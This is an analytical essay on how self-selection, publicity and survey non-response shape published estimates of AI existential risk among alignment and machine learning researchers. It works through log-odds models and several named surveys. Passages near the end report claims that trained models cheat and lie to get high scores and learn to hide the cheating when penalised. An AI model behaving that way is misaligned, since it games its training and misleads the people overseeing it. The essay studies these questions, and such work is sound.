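It is more realistic to assume that the chance of joining the field rises gradually with a person's estimate than that there is a sharp cutoff. People in AI safety and governance who answered the 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett gave estimates from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten, so some people with very low estimates do work in the field.

Suppose a person's chance of joining is proportional to e^(kx), where x is their log-odds and k measures how strongly opinion affects the choice. If log-odds in the starting population follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then log-odds among those who join follow a bell curve with the same spread, shifted up by kσ². This holds as long as nobody's chance of joining would exceed 100%. With k = 1, the chance of joining doubles whenever the odds double. If σ is 1.5, the median then rises by 2.25 in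 log-odds, from 5% to 33%, which is about as large a shift as the sharp cutoff produced.

Much weaker selection could account for the gap between the real groups. The median estimate was 5% among ML researchers in 2023 and about 10% in the 2021 survey of people in AI safety and governance, a difference of 0.75 in log-odds. For entry alone to produce that gap, k would have to be 0.33, which means that someone whose odds are twice a classmate's is about 26% more likely to take up the work. A tendency that slight would be hard to notice among one's own friends. The gap is only a rough figure, because the two surveys asked about different outcomes.

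Weak filters also accumulate. Someone's chance of passing all five stages is the product of the chances at each stage, so the values of k add up. Suppose that at every stage a person who assigns double the odds is 15% more likely to get through (k = 0.2). One such filter moves the median only from 5% to 7.6%, but five in a row move it to 33%. If some of the filters favour people who assign lower odds, they cancel part of the shift.

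Publicity can shift an estimate as much as the other four kinds of selection combined, because an editor can pick a single person. Suppose a journalist asks ten of the imaginary students, chosen at random, for their estimates. The published figure will typically be about 35% if the journalist quotes the most alarmed student and about 0.5% if the journalist quotes the calmest.

### The same survey from different histories

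So far nobody in the example has learned anything. Now the entrants study alignment for some years, and each changes their estimate by the same amount in log-odds. A survey then finds that the members' mean log-odds correspond to 35%. Any of the histories in this table would produce that result.

| Who joined | Mean on joining | Change in log-odds through study | Mean in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
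| people at random | 5% | +2.33 | 35% |
| those above 5% | 15% | +1.14 | 35% |
| those above 20% | 35% | 0 | 35% |
| those above 50% | 64% | −1.18 | 35% |

The survey average is the same in both rows. In the top row, alignment attracts ordinary people and the evidence alarms them, which an outsider would have good reason to take seriously. In the bottom row, the field attracts only people who already expect disaster, and the evidence makes them less worried, so an outsider who learns this should arguably become less worried too.

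Looking at every answer instead of the average can reveal a sharp cutoff, since a cutoff at 20% with no learning would leave nobody below 20%. Gradual selection leaves no such gap. If k = 1 and nobody learns anything, the members' estimates form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 33% with a standard deviation of 1.5. If people instead join at random and study adds 2.25 to everyone's log-odds, the curve is exactly the same. A survey of members at one moment therefore can't distinguish these two histories, however many people answer it.

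AI Impacts faces this problem in interpreting its two-decade gap. It thinks selection probably explains part of the gap, but says expertise is hard to rule out because AGI researchers may know something other AI researchers don't. It suggests treating the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias. That would be safe if every other influence pushed in the same direction as selection, but learning can push the other way, as in the bottom row of the table, making the selection effect larger than the gap.

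Other findings are ambiguous for the same reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Reading about these ideas may have made people worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about them.

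*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to showing the effect of selection. Before a public event at Harvard, the researchers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the band from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among ML researchers in 2023. If the audience's median was 50%, the gap is 2.94 in log-odds, more than in the invented field. The event can't have caused this gap, since the audience answered beforehand. The paper cites the self-selected audience as one likely reason, along with changes to the question, answers given in bands and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Some of the audience had presumably also read about the subject before attending, so part of the gap may come from what they had learned.

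To separate selection from learning, researchers need to ask the same people for estimates before any of them enter the field and again some years later, including people who considered entering but didn't and people who entered but left. The first round would show how entrants differed from the others before studying the problem, and the second would show how their estimates changed afterwards. Estimates from people who were assigned to study the problem would also help, since their opinions didn't lead them to it.

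Comparing newcomers with veterans is easier than asking the same people before and after they join the field, but it isn't reliable. If people who come to think alignment is easy tend to leave, the veterans will be more worried than the newcomers even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Before-and-after estimates still don't separate learning from motivated reasoning, because either could change a person's estimate after joining. Estimates from people who read the same material but gain nothing from either answer would help distinguish the two.

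### What selection leaves open

None of this shows that alignment researchers are wrong. A woman who becomes a dam inspector because she thinks she has seen a crack in the local dam has selected herself because of a belief, and there may well be a crack. In the example with the students, the entrants' mean is 35% because of who joined. It would be 35% whether alignment turned out to be easy or nearly impossible, so it isn't evidence for either.

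An outsider who began at 5% and then learns that the field's 35% is entirely due to selection should therefore stay at 5%. Dropping to 1% because the worried people are self-selected would be a mistake. If the outsider had already raised their estimate out of deference to the field, they should undo that increase but go no lower.

When selection explains part of the gap, an outsider can discount that part. If half of the 2.33 came from selection and the other half from sound learning, an outsider would take an estimate of about 14% from the field. That figure depends on the share due to selection, which nobody has measured so far.

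People who object to selection usually don't say how much it shifts an estimate, and often the direction is doubtful too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Their risk estimates could be too low because they like the technology, or too high because they expect powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe.

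Publicity could also bias estimates in either direction. Newspapers like alarming numbers, which could push published estimates up. But Jacob Coxon claimed in his resignation thread, which Zeteo reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press in order to sound sensible. A participant in another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *existential risk from ai survey results*, suggested that estimates people give publicly under their own names may be lower because of selection. Nanda publicly gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other people who think their number sounds ridiculous might well keep it private.

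Even within alignment research, the effect of who stays in the field is ambiguous. People who decide the problem is easy have a reason to leave, but so do people who decide it is hopeless, if they feel as Nanda does about work that wouldn't reduce the risk. If both groups left, the remaining researchers would be those who think alignment is difficult but manageable. Similarly, forecasters who became seriously worried about AI may have given up general forecasting to work on it, which would make the remaining forecasters seem less worried.

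A story that works equally well in reverse is weak evidence, however plausible it sounds. It becomes much more useful once someone attaches a size to it, because it can then be tested. It is almost impossible to dispute that alignment researchers are self-selected, but anyone could test the claim that a student with twice the odds is 26% more likely to join by recording students' estimates and later checking what work they took up.

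## Alignment researchers: concern as a reason for entering the field

Nobody has followed students into alignment research in this way, so anyone who wants to discount the field's estimates has to rely on indirect evidence. The usual argument is that people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up alignment than equally knowledgeable people who aren't worried. On this view, their worry comes from temperament, friends or reading habits more than from evidence, and years of study don't correct it, so the field's estimates will be high however hard alignment is.

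People who worry about AI are plausibly more likely to enter the field, and an old survey gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 550 people between 2012 and 2014. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Both groups answered the same survey, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds. If studying the field changed nobody's mind, and opinions started out as widely spread as those of the invented students, then someone who gave catastrophe twice the odds a classmate did would have to be about 45% more likely to enter. Philosophers of AI are only a rough stand-in for alignment researchers, though, because alignment barely existed as a job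 at the time.

It is much harder to show that the worry came from something other than evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the concern, is an awkward case for the critics because he at first believed that AI would be friendly, as the Los Angeles Times reports, and only later concluded that it could lead to human extinction. Most people who joined after him could read his arguments, and the replies to them, for years before they applied for a job. A survey on their first day at work would show that they were already worried, but part of that worry came from studying the problem, and being persuaded before they were hired isn't in itself a bias.

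Studying alignment seems to correct people's initial concerns about at least one scenario. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people in AI safety and governance about the scenario that first made the subject famous, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Of the respondents, 69% said they now considered it less likely than in their first year in the field. This is some evidence that newcomers arrive with an exaggerated fear and lose part of it. But the respondents were relying on memory, and the survey missed people who had left the field. Some respondents may also have shifted their worry to other scenarios without becoming less worried overall.

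### What the surveys found

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran their survey in August 2020 and published a summary in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers and 75 replied, according to a summary in the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. This 56% response rate is several times what AI Impacts gets from ML researchers, so non-response bias is probably a smaller problem here. The median risk estimate was about 10%, or about 25% assuming nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

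Most of the questions asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened and consider what had caused it. The median probabilities for the five scenarios were nearly equal, but respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also tended to worry slightly more about whatever they worked on. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in policy leaned towards war and misuse, and technical people towards systems that pursue the wrong goals. This could be selection on a small scale or a result of what each specialism teaches, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

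In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass the survey on. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied, and he published their answers in *existential risk from ai survey results*. One question asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

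Bensinger's second question comes closer to measuring alignment difficulty than most, because it excludes misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI system. It is still an imperfect measure, because respondents disagreed about whether a future that is wonderful but drastically worse than the best one possible should count. One respondent who answered 50% added that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Those two figures differ by 1.73 in log-odds, more than the gap between philosophers of AI and technical researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey.

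The answers Bensinger quoted to this question range from 2% to 96%, so the most worried respondent of those quoted gave odds nearly 1,200 times those of the least worried. This ratio isn't directly comparable to the 28-fold gap between superforecasters and everyone else, because the extremes of one group usually lie further apart than the medians of two. But the answers vary too widely for "what alignment researchers think" to describe a single view.

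Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to the one in his first question. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as researchers, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since he first made the prediction in 2017, but that the result also cast doubt on the prediction itself. Respondents with high estimates left many more substantive comments than those with low ones, which suggests how an insider who judged the field by its discussions could overestimate his colleagues' alarm.

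The most recent survey covers leaders of the field who attended a Summit on Existential Security in 2026. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers invited people already concerned with such risks, and some attendees answered after reading memos that others had written for the event.

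| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 | AI-related catastrophe | about 10% | 0.1% to 100% |
| May 2021, researchers on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 | a drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% | 2% to 96% in the answers quoted |
| February 2026, summit attendees | 59 published | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 5% to 95% |

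The medians are not good evidence of a trend. The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to many of the same organisations only nine months apart, yet their medians differ by 1.35 in log-odds. Differences in wording and in the choice of respondents can produce a gap of that size without any change of opinion.

The spread of the summit answers is more informative, with the middle half lying between 14% and 50%. If the answers followed a bell curve in log-odds, its standard deviation would be about 1.35. If the field admitted only people above a fixed level of worry, as in the invented example of the students, a population with a standard deviation of 1.5 would produce a group with a standard deviation of about 0.7. So the field has nothing like a minimum level of worry for entry. The chance of entering could still rise gradually with worry, since that would leave the spread unchanged.

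Another comparison suggests that the people most involved in the field are not always the most worried. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who attended for one evening, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. People who have made the field their career report lower figures in all three surveys. The questions differ, so this proves little, but it is what one would expect if studying the problem makes some alarmed people less worried, or if the most alarmed people don't become researchers.

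None of these surveys asks directly how hard alignment is. The technology company AE Studio came closer in a survey of alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that respondents generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They also accurately predicted how promising their colleagues would find various lines of research. Their accuracy is good evidence that they are experts in Goldman's weak sense, meaning that they know the state of the debate, but it isn't evidence about whether the debate is heading towards the truth.

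Who counts as an alignment researcher depends on who draws up the list. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) polled a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" that included Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. Both have thought a good deal about AI, but few people would consider either an expert in finding out why a training run produced a deceptive model.

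### How people get in

The field is small enough for a few institutions to shape it. People planning surveys of its researchers listed 135 names in 2020 and about 117 in 2021, whereas AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 ML researchers in 2024. Stephen McAleese counted staff at each organisation and estimated that the field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, a little over half of them technical.

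In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field recruits and what it treats as knowledge. They describe a community that grew out of the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their account, the activities that recruit people and those that produce the field's claims reinforce each other. Someone might come across the arguments on a forum, get advice from a careers charity that considers AI risk a top priority, and win a prize from judges who share that view. A funder with the same concern might then pay for a fellowship, usually a few months of supervised research.

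One job advertisement shows how this selection works in practice. Patel interviewed Christiano for more than three hours in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, and the episode page carried a notice from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was hiring for twenty-two roles to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. The page is a sensible place to look for staff, but people who find the subject silly are unlikely to see the notice there.

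Bensinger's survey and the one by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also included staff at Open Philanthropy, a funder that helps to decide which research gets done. Some of the opinions that outsiders read as the field's independent judgement therefore came from a funder.

People who enter the field by these routes almost inevitably agree that the subject is important, but the surveys show that they disagree about the size of the danger. The routes don't keep critics out either. The complaint about quoting safety researchers without a caveat appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of those researchers read and post. But Ahmed and colleagues' account gives reason to doubt that their estimates are independent, so Goldman's warning about counting heads applies to whatever the researchers do agree on.

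Nobody has published figures on whether fellowships and funders prefer worried applicants to equally able unworried ones. These organizations may select mainly for technical skill, and unworried people may not apply. As AI companies hire more people for safety work, some newcomers probably join because the job is interesting and well paid, which would weaken the selection for concern.

### The comparison with philosophers of religion

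Critics often compare alignment researchers with philosophers of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. If nobody had ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as non-theists to choose the specialism to produce this gap.

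Selection by concern appears to be weaker in alignment. The summit's median of 25% and the 10% that ML researchers gave in December 2024 differ by 1.10 in log-odds, close to the gap in the older Müller and Bostrom survey. Selection strong enough to explain either gap would make someone whose estimate is 50% roughly four times as likely to enter the field as someone whose estimate is 5%, which is still a large difference but far less than 15 times.

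The two fields are similar in that researchers in both cannot look up the answer to their main question, and often choose the subject because they already hold a view on it. They also learn the subject from books by people who did the same. An outsider who polled the specialists in either field would therefore be partly counting the views they held when they entered it.

The comparison with philosophers of religion is weaker on how people come to hold their views. Many believers acquired their faith as children, long before they read any philosophy. Hardly anyone grows up in a family that fears misaligned AI, so the worry usually starts with an argument or a piece of news, which is sometimes a good reason to worry. Alignment researchers also get new evidence of a kind that philosophers of religion don't, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

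Selection by belief is in one respect stronger in alignment than in philosophy of religion. A philosopher who stops believing in God can keep writing about God, and atheists do publish in the field. An alignment researcher who decides that the problem will more or less be solved without special effort loses the main reason for doing the job, and perhaps the justification for their next grant.

A participant in the online discussion *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* proposed a better test than counting how many researchers are worried, which is to look for people who switch to alignment from building more capable systems. On this view, such a switch would be evidence that technical insight leads to worry, while researchers who have always worked on alignment provide little evidence. The idea is good, but the test should also count people who leave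 alignment to build systems, and the many who understand the technology just as well and stay where they are.

### Leaving, staying and never joining

People who think alignment is easy have a reason to stay out of the field, but so do people who think it is hopeless, who may see more sense in campaigning for a ban than in doing research. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times, "We need to stop AI now." A survey of only technical researchers could miss many people who share his view.

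Suppose that among people with a technical interest in alignment, the median estimate of the probability that it fails is 20%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If those below 5% (about 15% of the group) lose interest and those above 80% (about 3%) give up, the median among those who stay is 24%. Two-sided selection of this kind barely changes the median, but it removes the people who would have argued hardest that the field has misjudged the problem.

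Believing that the work helps probably matters more for entering the field than any particular level of worry. Respondents to Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey put the risk at 25% if nobody made an effort, and evidently thought that effort could prevent more than half of it. People who doubt this have less reason to be in the field. The filter isn't strict, though, since AE Studio's respondents were pessimistic about the field's progress and still worked in it. A researcher can believe that the field is failing but that their own project is an exception.

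AI companies also filter researchers by their views. They need safety staff who think the next model can be aligned, and people who think so can help build it with an easier conscience. The Los Angeles Times lists disagreement over the dangers of AI among the reasons a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A departure like that lowers the average level of worry at one company and raises it at another, so a journalist would get different answers depending on which company's staff they asked.

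### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

The statements that brought this debate into the newspapers in September 2026 came from people in three different positions. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was not an alignment researcher. His best-known claim, which appears in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, was that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The claim is about other people's beliefs, which Coxon knew through the colleagues he happened to talk to. He gave no probability, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

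Coxon is close to what the critics had asked for, someone from the capabilities side whose experience left him alarmed. He also had less to gain than most. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares vest after six. In the same interview he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what pressure to win would do later. Still, he is one person, and the public heard of him because he left, while colleagues who did the same work and weighed the same evidence without becoming alarmed had no reason to post about it.

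Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was employed there when he agreed with Coxon and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He added that present models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to. The newspapers mostly repeated the percentage, though his remark about the plan is much more informative about the difficulty of alignment.

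His employment gives outsiders conflicting reasons for suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. The head of an alignment team also has an interest in people thinking that alignment is unsolved. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be a strange way to promote it. Samuel Marks, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, supported Coxon as well, and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces his note that he was writing in a personal capacity.

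Coxon's thread drew more than 110 million views by Axios's count. Similar warnings had been public for years, but Fortune (2026) suggests this one spread further because the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, many were already uneasy about jobs and data centres, and Hubinger had quickly replied to agree. These explanations have little to do with whether Coxon knew more than earlier critics, so the size of the thread's audience is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

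Paul Christiano's statement, published as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, deserves more attention than Coxon's. He wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", citing the recent pace of AI progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Chivers (2026) writes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano had long believed AI would develop gradually and that people could make it safe.

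Selection at entry can explain why a field contains worried people, but not why a man who had been in the field for about a decade became more worried. By his own account, he changed his estimate because of evidence. Publicity is still a source of selection, because a researcher who had grown calmer over the same period would probably not have made headlines.

In his earlier interview with Patel, Christiano gave what the episode notes call relatively modest timelines for very powerful AI, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026 he thought there was a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The blogger Zvi (2026) reports that figure in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* and remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture closely resembles the one he might have given in 2016.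 If so, most of his new alarm is about how little time is left, and outsiders shouldn't take it as evidence that alignment has turned out much harder than he thought.

Some of it does concern alignment. In lectures that same month, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argued that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and said he hoped they would do better than that. Quoting only the 50% figure would leave out the condition and most of what he was recommending.

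### Volcanologists

Alignment researchers have a good reply to the charge of self-selection. Somebody has to study a danger to find out how large it is, and most of the people who volunteer will be those whom it worries or fascinates. Disqualifying researchers because they were concerned at the outset would leave few or no experts on any hazard. Volcanologists presumably care more about volcanoes than other geologists do, but a mayor whose town was near an active volcano would still consult them rather than an expert on river sediment.

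This shows that alignment researchers' reasons for joining the field don't justify ignoring them, but it doesn't make their probabilities as good as a volcanologist's. Volcanoes erupt fairly often, so volcanologists can compare their warnings with what happened, and officials would soon stop listening to one who raised the alarm every week. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people without a technical background take Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate because it comes from the head of alignment science. Yet, as Gold points out, nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* adds that almost every other forecast policymakers see comes from a validated model or method, while these probabilities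 do not. Its writers don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them, Arvind Narayanan, advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

Their objection applies equally to low estimates, since an engineer who puts the danger at one in ten thousand has no validated model either.

Besides estimating the chance of an eruption, volcanologists measure gases, tremors and the swelling of the ground, and they can explain what each one means. Alignment researchers do comparable work when they find that penalising a model for cheating has taught it to hide the cheating. Other laboratories, including sceptical ones, can repeat the experiment, and the result won't depend on why the original team entered the field. Selection can still influence which experiments people think of running, since someone who expects deception is more likely to look for it.

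The same distinction applies to Hubinger's post. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His job puts him in a position to know that, and a company that did have a plan could publish it for others to examine. His job helps him much less with the 10% estimate. A minister could reasonably act on what he says about the plan while treating the percentage as one well-informed person's opinion, in a field where others equally well informed say 2% or 96%.

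## Machine learning researchers: technical knowledge without study of the problem

Machine learning researchers seem like the obvious people to ask for a second opinion on the difficulty of alignment, because they know how the systems behave in training and few of them chose their careers out of fear of AI. Most of what outsiders know about their views comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has run much the same survey four times. Some respondents had discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most before taking the survey.

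### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts writes individually to everyone it can reach who has recently published in certain leading venues. These were two conferences for the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and six conferences and journals from 2023 on. In the table, the response to the first round comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the forecast years and latest results come from Portfolio.

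| Round | Replies | Response rate | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The risk estimate for 2016 is for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and the later ones are for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

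AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so the responses predate the attack on Hugging Face and most of the progress that alarmed Christiano. It analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The median doubled between the last two rounds, but opinion seems to have changed less than that suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People asked for a probability usually pick a round number, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in the latest round gave 10% or more. If two in a hundred respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would probably not have moved.

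The spread is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey whose date and median match this one. The median was 10%, but a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, a 33-fold difference in odds between those two points. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That fairly describes the numbers, but the researchers don't necessarily form two camps. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

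Most retellings simplify the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Both versions leave out disempowerment. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. It says the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

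### Questions about control and difficulty

Of the three versions of the risk question, the one closest to alignment asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. It excludes deliberate misuse but doesn't isolate alignment.

In 2023 the median answer to this version was 10%, compared with 5% for each of the other two. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the same pattern had appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Kahneman's early work with Amos Tversky found many people making the same mistake, rating a detailed story as more likely than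 a vaguer one that includes it.

Changing a few words in the question can therefore shift ML researchers' median answer by as much as the gap between them and the people in AI safety and governance whom Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed.

AI Impacts also asks about difficulty directly. Respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell argues that if a system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme while pursuing its objective. Respondents then rate how important this problem is, how valuable it is to work on today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 a majority rated it harder or much harder than other problems. Most also considered it very important or among the most important problems in the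 field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

This is better evidence about alignment difficulty than any of the risk estimates, because the answer doesn't depend on politics or on when powerful systems arrive. ML researchers also know how hard other problems in AI have been, but some of them had little basis for judging alignment beyond the paragraph they had just read. "Harder" also has no fixed meaning here. Researchers have solved problems that once looked very hard, so a respondent who ticks "much harder" may expect a solution in fifteen years or never.

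When asked, most ML researchers did not say that alignment was easy. Those who gave low risk estimates are more likely to think that the systems in question are far off, or that other people will deal with the problem in time. The 5% median therefore probably doesn't mean that ML researchers expect alignment to go smoothly.

### Whether thinking about it makes a difference

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The choices ran from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in it. Among respondents who answered "very little" or "a little", the median risk estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts says that the estimates of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" were similar but somewhat higher.

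That small difference could come from selection or from learning. The similarity between the groups is more surprising. If thinking about superhuman machines changed ML researchers' estimates a great deal, and mostly in the same direction, the groups would be further apart. Perhaps it raises some estimates and lowers others, or perhaps most people keep the number that first occurred to them. In either case, a good part of the 5% consensus consists of first impressions. The researchers' technical training gives these impressions some value, but they are not a substitute for studying the problem.

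### How much non-response could matter

A survey with a 10% response rate misses the views of nine in ten of the people invited. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose that concerned researchers reply k times as often as unconcerned ones. The odds of finding a concerned person among those who answered are then k times the odds in the whole field. If s is the share of concerned people among those who answered, dividing the odds by k and converting back gives

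true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that about 40% of respondents to an earlier AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or 18%. When one group is k times as likely to reply, the correction subtracts ln k from the log-odds, here 1.10, so non-response behaves like the other filters between a population and its published estimate.

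The table applies the formula to that 40% and to two figures from the December 2024 round.

| k | 40% gave more than 10% (earlier survey) | 51% gave at least 10% | 75% gave more than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 41% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 60% |
| 3 | 18% | 26% | 50% |

In the bottom right cell, the median risk estimate among all ML researchers would be about 1% instead of 10%. The median would fall below 10% even if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were only 5% more likely to reply than the rest.

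The response rate limits how large k can be. Suppose 10 of every 100 people invited reply, and 4 of the 10 are concerned. If the 90 who didn't reply were all unconcerned, k would be 16 and the true share of concerned people would be 4%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett got replies from 56% of the people they wrote to. At that rate, still assuming that 40% of respondents are concerned, k could be at most 2.3 and the true share at least 22%.

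The worst case is very unlikely, and AI Impacts has tried hard to show that k is close to 1. Its response to the concern that people dropped out is convincing. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. Even if the people missing at each of these two stages were the least concerned 5%, the median would still be 5%.

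The remaining group is the people who never began the survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts offered a payment, often $50, to give people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some researchers may have recognised the senders as people close to the AI safety community, but when Grace tried different logos in 2022, including MIRI's, response rates barely differed.

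Alignment researchers were probably keener than others to take part, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were alignment researchers. Some known distortions lower the survey's risk estimate. For example, people whose first degree was from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who did reply gave higher risk estimates.

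The best argument against a large k is the median of 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject, because they had no cause to promote. But it doesn't cover researchers who find all talk about the future of AI tiresome. They might delete an email about "the future of AI progress" unread, and would probably have given low estimates. AI Impacts gave people who declined in 2024 a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers out of many thousands can't settle the question. A k of 3 looks too high, but a k of 1.2 would be hard to detect and would bring the latest median below 10%.

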